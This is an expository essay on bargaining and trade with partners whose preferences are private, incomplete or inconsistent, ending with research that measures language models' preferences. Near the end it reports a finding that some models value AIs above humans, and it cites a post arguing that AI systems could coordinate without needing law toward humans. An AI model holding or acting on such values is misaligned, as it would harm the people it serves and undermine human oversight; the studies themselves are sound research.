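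The best procedure is often complicated, and designing it requires knowing the probabilities of both parties' values. A fixed price requires less information, but it can't guarantee any particular fraction of the gains from trade. According to *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026), for any fraction, however small, there are probabilities for which no fixed price secures it. The paper also reports that fixed prices are the only budget-balanced procedures in which honesty is each party's best choice whatever the other does. *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) finds that the fraction a fixed price can guarantee shrinks as worthwhile trades become rarer. Intuitively, if such trades are rare and spread over a wide range of prices, any one price will allow only a few of them.

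These failures occur only when the two parties are quite different. Kang and Vondrák show that if the buyer's and seller's values follow the same probability distribution, the best fixed price is the average value, and it always secures at least half the gains. This assumption fits two collectors trading a stamp that either might have owned, but not someone trying to sell a house to a person who probably doesn't want one.

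### Haggling over used cars

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) measured how much professionals lose in practice. It studied about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale auctions, where dealers buy used cars from other dealers, rental companies and banks. The seller sets a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below it, the seller and the highest bidder can make each other offers.

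Larsen estimated buyers' values for the cars from their bids, and put bounds on sellers' values from how the sellers responded to the auction price. A seller who accepts $9,000 can't value the car at more than that, and one who walks away can't value it at less. Larsen could then compare the actual deals with those the parties would have made with full information, and with those the best procedure would produce when the parties keep their values private.

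About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of these the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The parties lost 17 to 23% of the possible gains from trade on dealers' cars and 12 to 20% on large companies' cars. Private information alone accounts for very little of this loss. Even with private values, the best bargaining procedure would have lost only about $9 to $59 per car compared with full information. Actual haggling lost a further $377 to $1,123 per car on dealers' cars and $223 to $834 on large companies' cars.

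Private values probably matter so little here because the auction has already found the keenest buyer, so most pairs who negotiate have plenty to gain. Larsen suggests that they still lose so much perhaps because they have settled into an inefficient way of haggling, or because alternating offers are a poor procedure. Perhaps no realistic procedure would do much better, since the theoretical procedure needs rules that may be too complicated for traders to follow and assumes that everyone knows the probabilities of everyone's values.

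*Bargaining with incomplete information* (1984) describes how parties can also lose gains from trade through delay. In its model, they can keep making offers indefinitely but lose value by waiting. Those who expect to gain most are the most impatient and settle first, so a party who holds out signals that the deal is worth less to them. The losses are larger when the parties are more uncertain about each other's preferences.

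### Haggling on eBay

Ordinary people seem to miss even more trades. On eBay, sellers can invite offers below their listed price, and each side can then make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analysed 25.4 million of these negotiations from 2012 and 2013. The average listed price was $95. Buyers' first offers averaged 61% of the listed price, and buyers who reached a deal paid about 73% on average. Only 45% of negotiations ended in agreement.

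Many failed negotiations may have failed because the seller valued the item more than the buyer did. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) separates these cases from the others by bounding the values that could explain each side's decisions. It estimates that, for the median product, 37% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more. The share of such items that go unsold may be lower, because the seller may still find another buyer.

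Buyers and sellers also do things that are hard to explain as strategic bargaining over private values. Backus and colleagues found that people often offer the midpoint between the last two offers, and that the other side is more likely to accept the midpoint than some offers that are better for them. For example, if a seller has asked for $100 and a buyer has offered $60, the seller may be more likely to accept a next offer of $80 than one of $82. This norm helps people agree, but it doesn't make their offers honest. As Backus and Tadelis (2020) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, anyone who expects it has a reason to open with an extreme offer, because that moves the midpoint.

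Backus and Tadelis also describe how sellers can reveal something about their values without stating them. Sellers who list an item at a multiple of $100 get first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who ask for a nearby, more precise price, but they are 15 to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis argue that these sellers use round numbers to signal that they are keen to make a deal. Buyers can believe the signal because a patient seller, who would rather wait for a good price, doesn't want to attract low offers.

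Talking also makes a deal slightly more likely. In 2016, eBay's German site began letting people attach messages to their offers, and those who did became 7% more likely to reach a deal. The effect took about four weeks to develop, apparently because sellers had to learn what to write.

### Exchanging concessions

Parties negotiating over several issues can reach an agreement and still miss possible gains. Suppose a restaurant and a wine merchant have settled on a price but not on delivery or payment. The restaurant cares most about getting daily deliveries, because its cellar is tiny, but would also like 60 days to pay. The merchant cares most about being paid at once, because it is short of cash, but would also prefer to deliver weekly. Each party values getting its way on its main issue at 6 and on the other issue at 2. Meeting halfway on an issue is worth half as much, and giving in is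 worth nothing.

| Deal | Restaurant | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Daily deliveries, payment at once | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Weekly deliveries, payment after 60 days | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Compared with splitting every difference, both parties do better if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. This Pareto improvement is also the Nash bargaining solution if failing to agree is worth nothing to either party. To find it, each party needs to know only which issue matters more to the other.

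The restaurant and the merchant will miss this deal if each assumes that the other has the same priorities. The restaurant would then think that daily deliveries with immediate payment are worth 6 to itself and only 2 to the merchant, and might never suggest them for fear of seeming greedy. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie error. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) defines it as assuming that the other party's interests are directly opposed to one's own, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

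The error is common. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie found it in negotiators' numerical estimates, ratings and what they said while thinking aloud. Many corrected it during the talks, and those who didn't were less successful. Thompson and Hastie's *Social perception in negotiation* (1990) found that negotiators who learned about the other party's interests early earned more than those who learned late.

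Some negotiators fail to notice when they want the same thing. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation by Thompson in which both parties had identical preferences on two of eight issues. On at least one of those two, 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred. Those who did agree on it often thought they had beaten the other side. *Social perception in negotiation* treats failing to notice a shared preference as a separate mistake from the fixed-pie error, because people who made one weren't especially likely to make the other.

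The restaurant can look for a trade by offering the merchant two packages that the restaurant values equally. In the first, it gets daily deliveries and pays at once, which is worth 6 to it. In the second, it gets two thirds of what it wants on deliveries and all 60 days to pay, which is worth 4 + 2 = 6. If the merchant had the restaurant's priorities, each package would be worth 2 to the merchant, so it would have no preference. In fact, the first is worth 6 to the merchant and the second about 0.7. A clear preference for one package therefore shows that the restaurant and the merchant have different priorities, and it shows which issue each should concede on.

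This may work less smoothly with suspicious people. Thompson and Loewenstein note that people tend to value a concession less when the other side offers it, so a merchant might wonder what is wrong with the package he likes.

Negotiating over several issues doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate either. Once the restaurant knows that the merchant badly needs cash, it can pretend to care a great deal about paying slowly. If it demands daily deliveries and a third of what it wants on payment, it gets about 6.7 and the merchant gets 4, which is no worse for the merchant than meeting halfway on everything. Fixed prices don't solve the problem in general. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, prove that with several units or several kinds of goods, a version of the Myerson–Satterthwaite result holds even if someone else sets the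 prices.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and machines handle trades like these. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. The players took turns, nine in all, offering some chips of one colour for some of another. Everyone could see who held which chips and which trades went through. The players couldn't talk, and human players kept the money they gained.

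The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours of chips. Groups of AI agents then played the same games with the same starting chips. Some agents ran on language models, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Others were Bayesian agents, programs written for this game that learn from other players' answers. For example, suppose a Bayesian agent offers four green chips, worth $2, for five red ones. If another player declines, the agent infers that red chips are worth at least 40 cents each to that player, and takes this into account in its next offer.

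The table shows the average share of the maximum gain that each kind of group achieved. The maximum is the most the players could have gained together with full information, without leaving anyone worse off than at the start.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

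With two colours, none of the differences between people and the basic AI agents were statistically significant. With three or four, the Bayesian agents did significantly better than people and Gemini did significantly worse. GPT-4o's results were never clearly different from people's.

GPT-4o and the human players traded in different ways, though. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o gave away about 1.8 chips for each one it received in its successful three-colour offers, and gained only 44 cents per trade, compared with $1.21 for people. The Bayesian agents gained $3.17 when someone accepted their offers, but other players often refused those offers. A client who looked only at total gains might think GPT-4o bargained as people do, and be surprised by how much it conceded.

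Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The Bayesian agents' lead also depends on the fact that each kind of player met only its own kind. A Bayesian agent assumes that others will accept any trade that benefits them immediately, which was true in these games. A person who worked this out could easily mislead the agent by turning down a few good offers early on, because it would conclude that her chips were worth more to her than they really were.

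## Trading with partners whose preferences have gaps, contradict themselves or change

A trade can fail even when both parties are honest about what they want. Suppose a café scores lamps on brightness and looks, and accepts a change only if neither score falls. A dollar counts as one point on both scores.

| | Brightness | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | 10 | 2 |
| Lamp B | 4 | 8 |

The café has lamp A, and a dealer offers to swap it for lamp B. The café would lose 6 points of brightness, so it refuses unless the dealer adds at least $6. If the café had started with lamp B, it would have lost 6 points of looks by swapping to lamp A, and it would again have asked for at least $6.

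Suppose the dealer values lamp A $4 more than lamp B. A café that averaged the two scores would rate both lamps at 6 and swap A for B plus $1. This café, which doesn't average them, would refuse even B plus the full $4. It would also refuse if it had lamp B and the dealer preferred B by $4. They can trade only if she values one lamp at least $6 more than the other.

When private values prevent a trade, someone who knew both parties' values could point out a deal that benefits both. Here no such deal exists, because any payment the dealer can afford leaves the café worse off on one of its scores.

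She might still succeed by changing the goods instead of the price. A stronger bulb for lamp B costs her $2 and adds 6 points of brightness, which brings the lamp to (10, 8). The café now prefers it to lamp A and swaps without payment, and the dealer is $2 better off. She could find this deal by asking the café what it disliked about the first offer.

She also needs to know how the café combines its scores. A more cautious café might judge each lamp by its lower score, which is 2 for lamp A and 4 for lamp B. It would pay up to $2 to swap A for B, even though it gives the lamps the same scores as the café that refuses.

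### Staying with the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley built a theory of choice around agents like the first café. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986, an agent's preferences have gaps because its beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Bewley's inertia assumption is that the agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers.

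Suppose a farmer and an insurer both think the chance of hail is somewhere between 5% and 15%, and neither minds risk as such. A policy would pay the farmer $1,000 if it hails. He will pay less than $50 for it, because at a 5% chance it is worth only $50. The insurer wants more than $150, because at a 15% chance the policy costs that much on average. They have the same information and beliefs, but they can't agree on a premium. Bewley suggests this may be why many kinds of insurance don't exist.

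The theory also explains why people who disagree rarely bet on their disagreements. If one person puts the chance of hail at 5 to 15% and another at 10 to 30%, no odds will suit them both. Two people will bet only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest.

Bewley says that rationality doesn't require inertia. An agent that chose arbitrarily between unranked options could be just as rational, so a dealer can't infer from a gap alone that her partner will keep the current option. Two agents with the same preferences may also pick different options from the same set, and afterwards neither will want to switch to the other's choice.

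Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* describes people whose preferences have gaps as having a band of valuations, so that they value gaining a little of a good less than they mind losing a little of it. They can still make many trades, since they will give up a good for enough of something else, but the gains from trading on small differences in taste may be slight. His chapter *The Rationality of Choice* (2025) argues that people with gaps can protect themselves from harm by keeping what they have unless an offer is clearly better. On this view, it is rational to ask more for a thing than one would pay for it.

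Inertia prevents the loss in Chang's money pump. Thornley's rule of never taking something worse than an option one has already turned down also prevents it, and allows more trades. Under his rule, the café could swap its lamp without being paid extra and still avoid the loss, as long as it remembered the lamp it gave up.

### Mugs, tokens and chocolate bars

Experiments have found that people behave much like the café. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University. For each price on a list, owners marked whether they would sell and the others marked whether they would buy. Because the mugs were given out at random, about 11 of the 22 should have been worth more to someone without one, and so should have been traded. In four rounds, only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades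 were possible at the market price. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that.

The students understood the rules. They had just traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a different value for each student, and three rounds of that market produced 12, 11 and 10 trades, almost exactly as many as theory predicts. Bargaining habits don't explain the gap. Another version used the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure to remove any reason to exaggerate, and the median owner still wanted $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25.

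Haggling face to face didn't help much. In another experiment, 35 pairs of students first bargained over a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other student, and 29 pairs made a deal. One student in each pair also had a chocolate bar, won in a simple game. About half of the bars should have been worth more to the other student, but only seven pairs traded the bar.

An experiment by Knetsch, which Kahneman and colleagues also describe, used no money. Students given a mug could swap it for a chocolate bar, and 89% kept the mug. In another class, students given the chocolate could swap it for a mug, and 90% kept the chocolate. A third class could choose either item, and 56% took the mug. Most students offered a swap refused it, whichever item they started with, just as the café did with its lamps.

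### Gaps, loss aversion or fear of trading

Economists call this reluctance the endowment effect. Kahneman and colleagues attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. An owner counts giving up a mug as a loss, while a buyer counts getting one as a gain, so the owner puts a higher price on the mug.

To test this, they added a third group of students, the choosers, who didn't own a mug but could pick either a mug or cash at each price. Choosers have the same options as sellers, since both go home with either the mug or the cash. The table shows the median values in two such experiments.

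| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students, mugs without price tags | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, mugs with price tags | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Loss aversion explains these figures fairly well if people dislike giving up a mug but don't much mind spending a few dollars. The theory of gaps explains them less well. Suppose a student considers a mug worth anything from $3 to $7. With inertia, she will sell for no less than $7 and buy for no more than $3. But a chooser has no status quo to keep, so the theory allows any answer in that range and doesn't explain why the choosers' median was so close to the buyers'. To explain that, we would have to assume that the choosers already thought of the money as theirs.

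If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who are more loss-averse should trade less. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, found no sign of this. They gave German households in a long-running survey either a towel or a notebook and let them swap at the end of the interview. Only 32% did, and willingness to swap was unrelated to loss aversion. *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that the effect arises after people have evaluated their options. On this account, people who can't rank two options keep what they have as a conservative policy, not because owning it makes them value it more.

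In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects to the loss-aversion explanation on more philosophical grounds. If someone's preferences change whenever her possessions do, she is in effect a different agent before and after each trade, so we can't say whether the trade made her better off. Preferences that have gaps but don't change avoid this problem. That makes the theory of gaps more appealing, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

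The two explanations are also more similar than they seem. Kahneman and colleagues note that nobody feels a loss when swapping a $5 bill for $6, because the $6 offsets the $5. They think the endowment effect can occur only when the good and the money are hard to compare. This explains why the tokens traded freely, and suggests that dealers who hold goods only to resell them should not show the effect.

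In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List tested experienced traders in two real markets, for sports memorabilia and collectors' pins, and found that the endowment effect faded as people gained experience. A follow-up experiment indicated that the experience itself made a difference, so the pattern probably isn't due only to people who trade easily being more likely to stay in the market.

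Experience doesn't always remove the effect. *Endowment Effects in the Field* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2017) studied 1.5 million Indian investors who had entered lotteries for shares in newly listed companies. Winners could sell their shares and losers could buy some on the market, so both groups should eventually have been about equally likely to own them. Yet winners were still more likely to hold the shares two years later. The difference was smaller, but still present, among investors with more experience of such lotteries.

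Experience might also work by making trading itself less worrying. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, separate uncertainty about which good a person wants from uncertainty about the trade itself, such as whether the other party is trying to trick them. When they made people give up what they had in a series of practice exchanges, the reluctance to trade disappeared in a later test.

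Each of the three causes probably operates in some people, and a dealer whose offer was refused would respond differently to each. If the partner's preferences have a gap, she can look for something like the stronger bulb. If the partner hates to lose what it has, she could offer the choice earlier next time, before it owns either item. If it distrusts the trade, the right to return the lamp within a week may be enough. She shouldn't conclude from the refusal alone that the partner prefers its own lamp.

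### Whether markets drain inconsistent people

A partner whose preferences have gaps tends to trade too little to lose much, but one whose preferences contradict each other may trade too much. We might expect a market full of profit-seeking traders to ruin people like the colleague with circular tastes in drinks.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that competition prevents this in a large class of cases. The consumers in their model can have almost any preferences about each period's consumption, and any beliefs, however wrong, about what they will do later. In a competitive market, no such consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with.

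Suppose that every Sunday a man wants to go to a concert the following Saturday, but by Friday he would rather stay at home. If only one dealer sells tickets, she can sell him one for $50 on Sunday and buy it back for $30 on Friday. He loses $20 a week and never goes to a concert. But if many dealers trade the same ticket and its market price is $40, a rival will undercut her on Sunday and outbid her on Friday. He then buys and sells at about $40, so changing his mind costs him nothing.

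This protection weakens if trading is costly. With a $1 fee on each trade, the man loses $2 a week even in a competitive market. If he realized on Sunday how he would feel on Friday, he wouldn't buy the ticket and would keep the $2. An earlier version of the paper, by Yariv and Laibson (2004), makes the general point that where there are transaction costs, people are likely to suffer such losses only if they are wrong about their own future behaviour.

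Laibson and Yariv point out that, since competition protects consistent and inconsistent people alike, we can't tell which kind a person is from their surviving in a market without such losses. This weakens the argument that competition will select for agents with consistent preferences. Someone who prospers in a busy market may also be less safe in a private deal, where no competitor would undercut the other trader.

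Competition is less helpful to people who misjudge what they are buying. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who ask one previous buyer of a lottery ticket how it turned out, and buy a ticket if that person did well. Suppose a ticket has a one-in-four chance of winning $10, so it is worth $2.50 on average, and a seller charges $9. A quarter of new customers will ask a winner, who came out $1 ahead, and will then buy a ticket for more than three times its average value.

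Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same kind of exploitation can happen in a market, through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. People buy because someone else made money from it, and no trader has to pick out a victim. This doesn't contradict the result about competition, because the mistake is different. The man with the concert tickets understands the tickets but doesn't know what he will want on Friday, while the lottery buyers are wrong about the ticket itself.

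Gym memberships show how firms can profit from wrong forecasts. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs for three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. Over their whole membership, they could have saved an average of $600.

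Some of these people may have wanted the flat fee to encourage themselves to go, since it made each extra visit free. But that doesn't explain why members on the monthly contract, who paid more for the right to cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a full year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence, with people overestimating both how often they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel if they don't.

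The gym members could read the price list, and nobody led them through a cycle of trades. A consumer can therefore be safe from money pumps and still pay $600 too much. A seller who wants to deal fairly with such a partner can charge by the visit, or end the contract automatically unless the partner renews it. She can do either without finding out which of the partner's conflicting preferences is the true one.

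### How much preferences change

The gym members' trouble came partly from assuming they would feel the same way later. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), Meier and Sprenger tested how much preferences change by repeatedly offering the same people, about 1,400 of them over two years, choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. The overall pattern of answers hardly changed. Individuals' answers were also fairly similar from one year to the next, but some people changed theirs considerably, and changes in their income or family didn't explain why.

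Attitudes to risk are also moderately stable. Schildberg-Hörisch's 2018 review, *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, reports that people tend to take fewer risks as they age and that events like an economic crisis can change their attitudes. *Social Preferences Are Stable over Long Periods of Time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2014) describes tests of the same people in rural Vietnam on four occasions between 2005 and 2011. Those who gave more money or labour to a shared project at one time tended to give more at other times too.

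Stability of this kind is of limited help to a trading partner. If two measurements of patience taken a year apart have a correlation of 0.5, someone who was one standard deviation more patient than average the first time will be, on average, half a standard deviation above average the second time. Part of the difference is noise, since people in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments often changed their answers within minutes. But a lender who relied on the first measurement would still be wrong about many individuals, even if she predicted the group very well.

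These studies also measure broad traits, which can stay the same while specific preferences change. A restaurant owner could be just as patient and cautious as he was last year but no longer want any port.

### Deals that need little knowledge of the future

The safest way to deal with changing preferences is to finish the trade before they change. If a merchant hands a restaurant a case of wine and gets $100 on the spot, she only needs to know that the restaurant wants the wine today.

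Many deals can't work this way, but the parties can often divide a long deal into short exchanges. Suppose the restaurant wants twelve cases over a year at $100 each. Each case costs the merchant $70 and is worth $120 to the restaurant. If she delivers all twelve on credit and the restaurant doesn't pay, she loses wine that cost her $840. If she delivers one case a month and waits for payment before delivering the next, she can lose only $70.

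Monthly deliveries also give the restaurant a reason to pay. If it keeps a case without paying, it saves $100 but loses the $20 it would have gained on each remaining case. With eleven cases to come, it would lose $220, so it pays. By the eighth delivery only four cases remain, worth $80 to it, and it would do better to keep the wine and the money. If both sides are purely selfish and can predict this, the arrangement may collapse much earlier, because the merchant won't deliver a case she expects to go unpaid, and the restaurant then has less to lose by cheating on earlier ones.

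A deposit solves this problem. If the restaurant leaves a little over $100 with someone both sides trust, and loses it if it fails to pay, then paying is better for it every month, including the last. Without the monthly stages, the deposit would have to be over $1,200 to have the same effect. As long as the restaurant will still want its deposit back, the merchant doesn't have to predict whether it will still like her or her wine.

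Money makes good collateral because almost every trader wants it, but the merchant might be tempted to keep it for the same reason, so someone neutral should hold it. The merchant could instead hold something that only the restaurant values, such as its handwritten recipe book. She would have little temptation to keep the book, but she would have to judge correctly how much the restaurant values it.

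A contract can also let a partner change its mind at a fair price. Suppose the merchant could sell a cancelled case elsewhere for $75 instead of $100, so a cancellation costs her $25. A $25 cancellation fee would cover that loss. Cancelling would then save the restaurant $75, so it will cancel only if the wine is now worth less than that to it. The wine therefore goes to whoever values it more, and the merchant doesn't need to know how much the restaurant values it.

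Bewley gives a reason to keep long contracts simple when the parties' valuations are vague. He imagines a firm's owners and employees who have the same information and agree on how to divide the gains fairly, but find it hard to tell what the business is worth. Each side can pretend to be more pessimistic or optimistic about its worth than it is, and no outsider can show that the claimed judgment is wrong. Bewley suggests that strikes and lockouts may exist to make this posturing costly.

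Negotiating every week wouldn't help, because owners who persuade the workers just once that times are hard will benefit for many weeks. The two sides may do better to bargain rarely and agree on something easy to evaluate, such as last year's wage adjusted for productivity and the cost of living. Such a contract will sometimes look too rigid, but each attempt to fine-tune it would give both sides another reason to posture.

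### Relying on law instead of shared values

All of these arrangements except immediate exchange need a way to make the parties keep their word. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that this enforcement matters more than what the parties want. His essay *Prefer Law To Values* is about which kinds of robots humans should want to live alongside. The LessWrong post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes its passage on robots far more capable than people.

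Hanson compares that future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect to offer their new neighbours many skills. They mostly care that the neighbours are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights", and they can live comfortably among people whose tastes and customs they don't share. Hanson thinks humans could prosper for a long time on the income from their property if robots used the same law to keep peace with humans as they used among themselves.

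The argument applies to any partner with unfamiliar preferences. A customer buying bread from a stranger relies on the fact that he will be in trouble if he takes her money and keeps the loaf, so she doesn't need to know his philosophy of life. A legal system can also protect millions of people who have never met, which would be impossible if each had to learn the others' preferences first.

But even when the law enforces an agreement, each party still has to know that the other has something to lose and wants to keep it. Suppose someone could gain $100 by breaking an agreement, and the courts catch half of those who do. A fine will deter him only if it is above $200. If he owns just $150, no fine is large enough. If he doesn't care about money, or will be out of reach by the time the case comes up, even a very large fine may not work.

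The courts also need to be stronger than the people they judge, or have the support of others who are. Retirees are safe partly because their neighbours rely on the same property law to protect their own houses. If the neighbours no longer needed that law among themselves, they would have less reason to enforce it for a few elderly foreigners. This is why Hanson specifies that the robots use the same law among themselves and with humans. The LessWrong post disputes this assumption, arguing that AI systems able to merge their utility functions wouldn't need law to keep the peace with each other.

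### Choosing the form of a deal

Someone facing a partner whose preferences may be incomplete, inconsistent or short-lived can choose a form of deal in the following way.

1. If both sides can hand over everything now, do that, and ask the partner about the actual exchange instead of calculating its answer from separate prices.
2. If the partner refuses, ask whether it would also refuse the reverse exchange. If so, find out what it would lose in each direction and try to supply that before offering more money.
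3. If the partner accepts a series of exchanges, compare what it will have at the end with what it had at the start. For anything large or hard to undo, ask again on another day.
4. If one side has to perform later, split the deal into stages small enough that either party could bear the loss of one, and cover a single stage with a deposit.
5. If the deal can't be split, rely on a contract only if breaking it would cost the partner more than it would gain, after allowing for the chance that nobody enforces the penalty. Include a cancellation fee that covers the other side's loss.
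6. If no penalty would be large enough, offer only what you can afford to lose.

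## AI systems as trading partners

Language models already negotiate on behalf of people, as Claude did for Anthropic's employees, but a model might also have preferences of its own. Anyone who wanted to reward a model for better work, or for admitting to something it had hidden, would need to know what it prefers and whether offering it that would change its behaviour. Since 2025, researchers have measured the preferences of dozens of models, mostly by asking them to choose between two options. Researchers disagree about how consistent the models' answers are.

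### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt described two states of the world, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between the two.

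They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. Each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 above y's and both variances are 1/2, the model picks x about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it picks x about 69% of the time.

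The larger the language model, the better such a function fitted its choices. Larger models also gave firmer answers, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the figure for the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and that some include disturbing values, such as valuing AIs above humans.

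They treat the firmer answers as a sign that preferences become more complete as models grow. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the models couldn't answer that they had no view. A model that settled every hard comparison by some irrelevant rule, such as picking the longer description, would also answer firmly.

### Several rankings in one model

The fitted function treats any remaining inconsistency as noise around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life and jokes by funniness, and also chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

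OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman. For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large for any single ranking with independent errors to explain. They remained when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately.

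Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it had several rankings. For each question, it picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then either answers at random or follows that ranking, with the usual errors. To count the rankings, they use

exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ),

which gives less weight to rankings the model rarely uses. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, but if the model uses one of them 90% of the time, they count as about 1.4.

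| Model | Moral choices | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

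No model had a single ranking on all four tasks. The highest counts are the least reliable, because in simulations the method could recover up to four rankings but did worse with five. The estimates for Qwen 2.5 on moral choices and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives (about 2.8 to 3 rankings), and for DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3 on jokes, also need some care because the fitting procedure converged poorly. Correlated errors across items could also look like several rankings.

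A model can also have several rankings without having several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most, which looks like confusion about Denver. A mixture of values is more plausible for moral choices, because the models learned from texts by millions of people who disagree.

A model's average preferences are a poor guide to its preferences in a single conversation. If a model uses one preference ranking 60% of the time and a different one the other 40%, a trader who negotiates in one conversation and delivers in the next may in effect face two buyers with different preferences.

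### Improving an offer

A seller whose offer a buyer accepts will expect the buyer to accept a better version too. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models meet this expectation. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, that differed in one property. The versions of a new medicine, for example, might range from one that eases a few symptoms to one that cures the disease.

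After checking the ladders with another AI model, the researchers kept 100. They then had models choose between each step of a ladder and 30 statements from outside it, 20 times per pair. Write pₜ for how often a model picks step t over a particular statement. If its preferences are consistent, then

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences rose without a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning turned on. So a model may prefer A+ to A and choose A over B, but still choose B over A+.

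The test is harsh, because a model fails a sequence if it picks one step in 10 of 20 trials and the next step up in 9. A model with an independent 92% chance of avoiding a dip at each of the six steps up would pass only 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of the sequences. The AI models' choices did depend on the ladders, since a statistical model given the step numbers predicted unseen choices much better than one given shuffled step numbers.

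Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency grows with model size, but Ajayi and colleagues did not. The table shows the share of sequences without a dip for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the smallest version reason before answering helped more than replacing it with the largest. But GLM-4.5's share fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

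Results also varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the sequences about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. Alternatively, the models may have preferential gaps and answer arbitrarily when forced to choose.

### Choosing between portfolios

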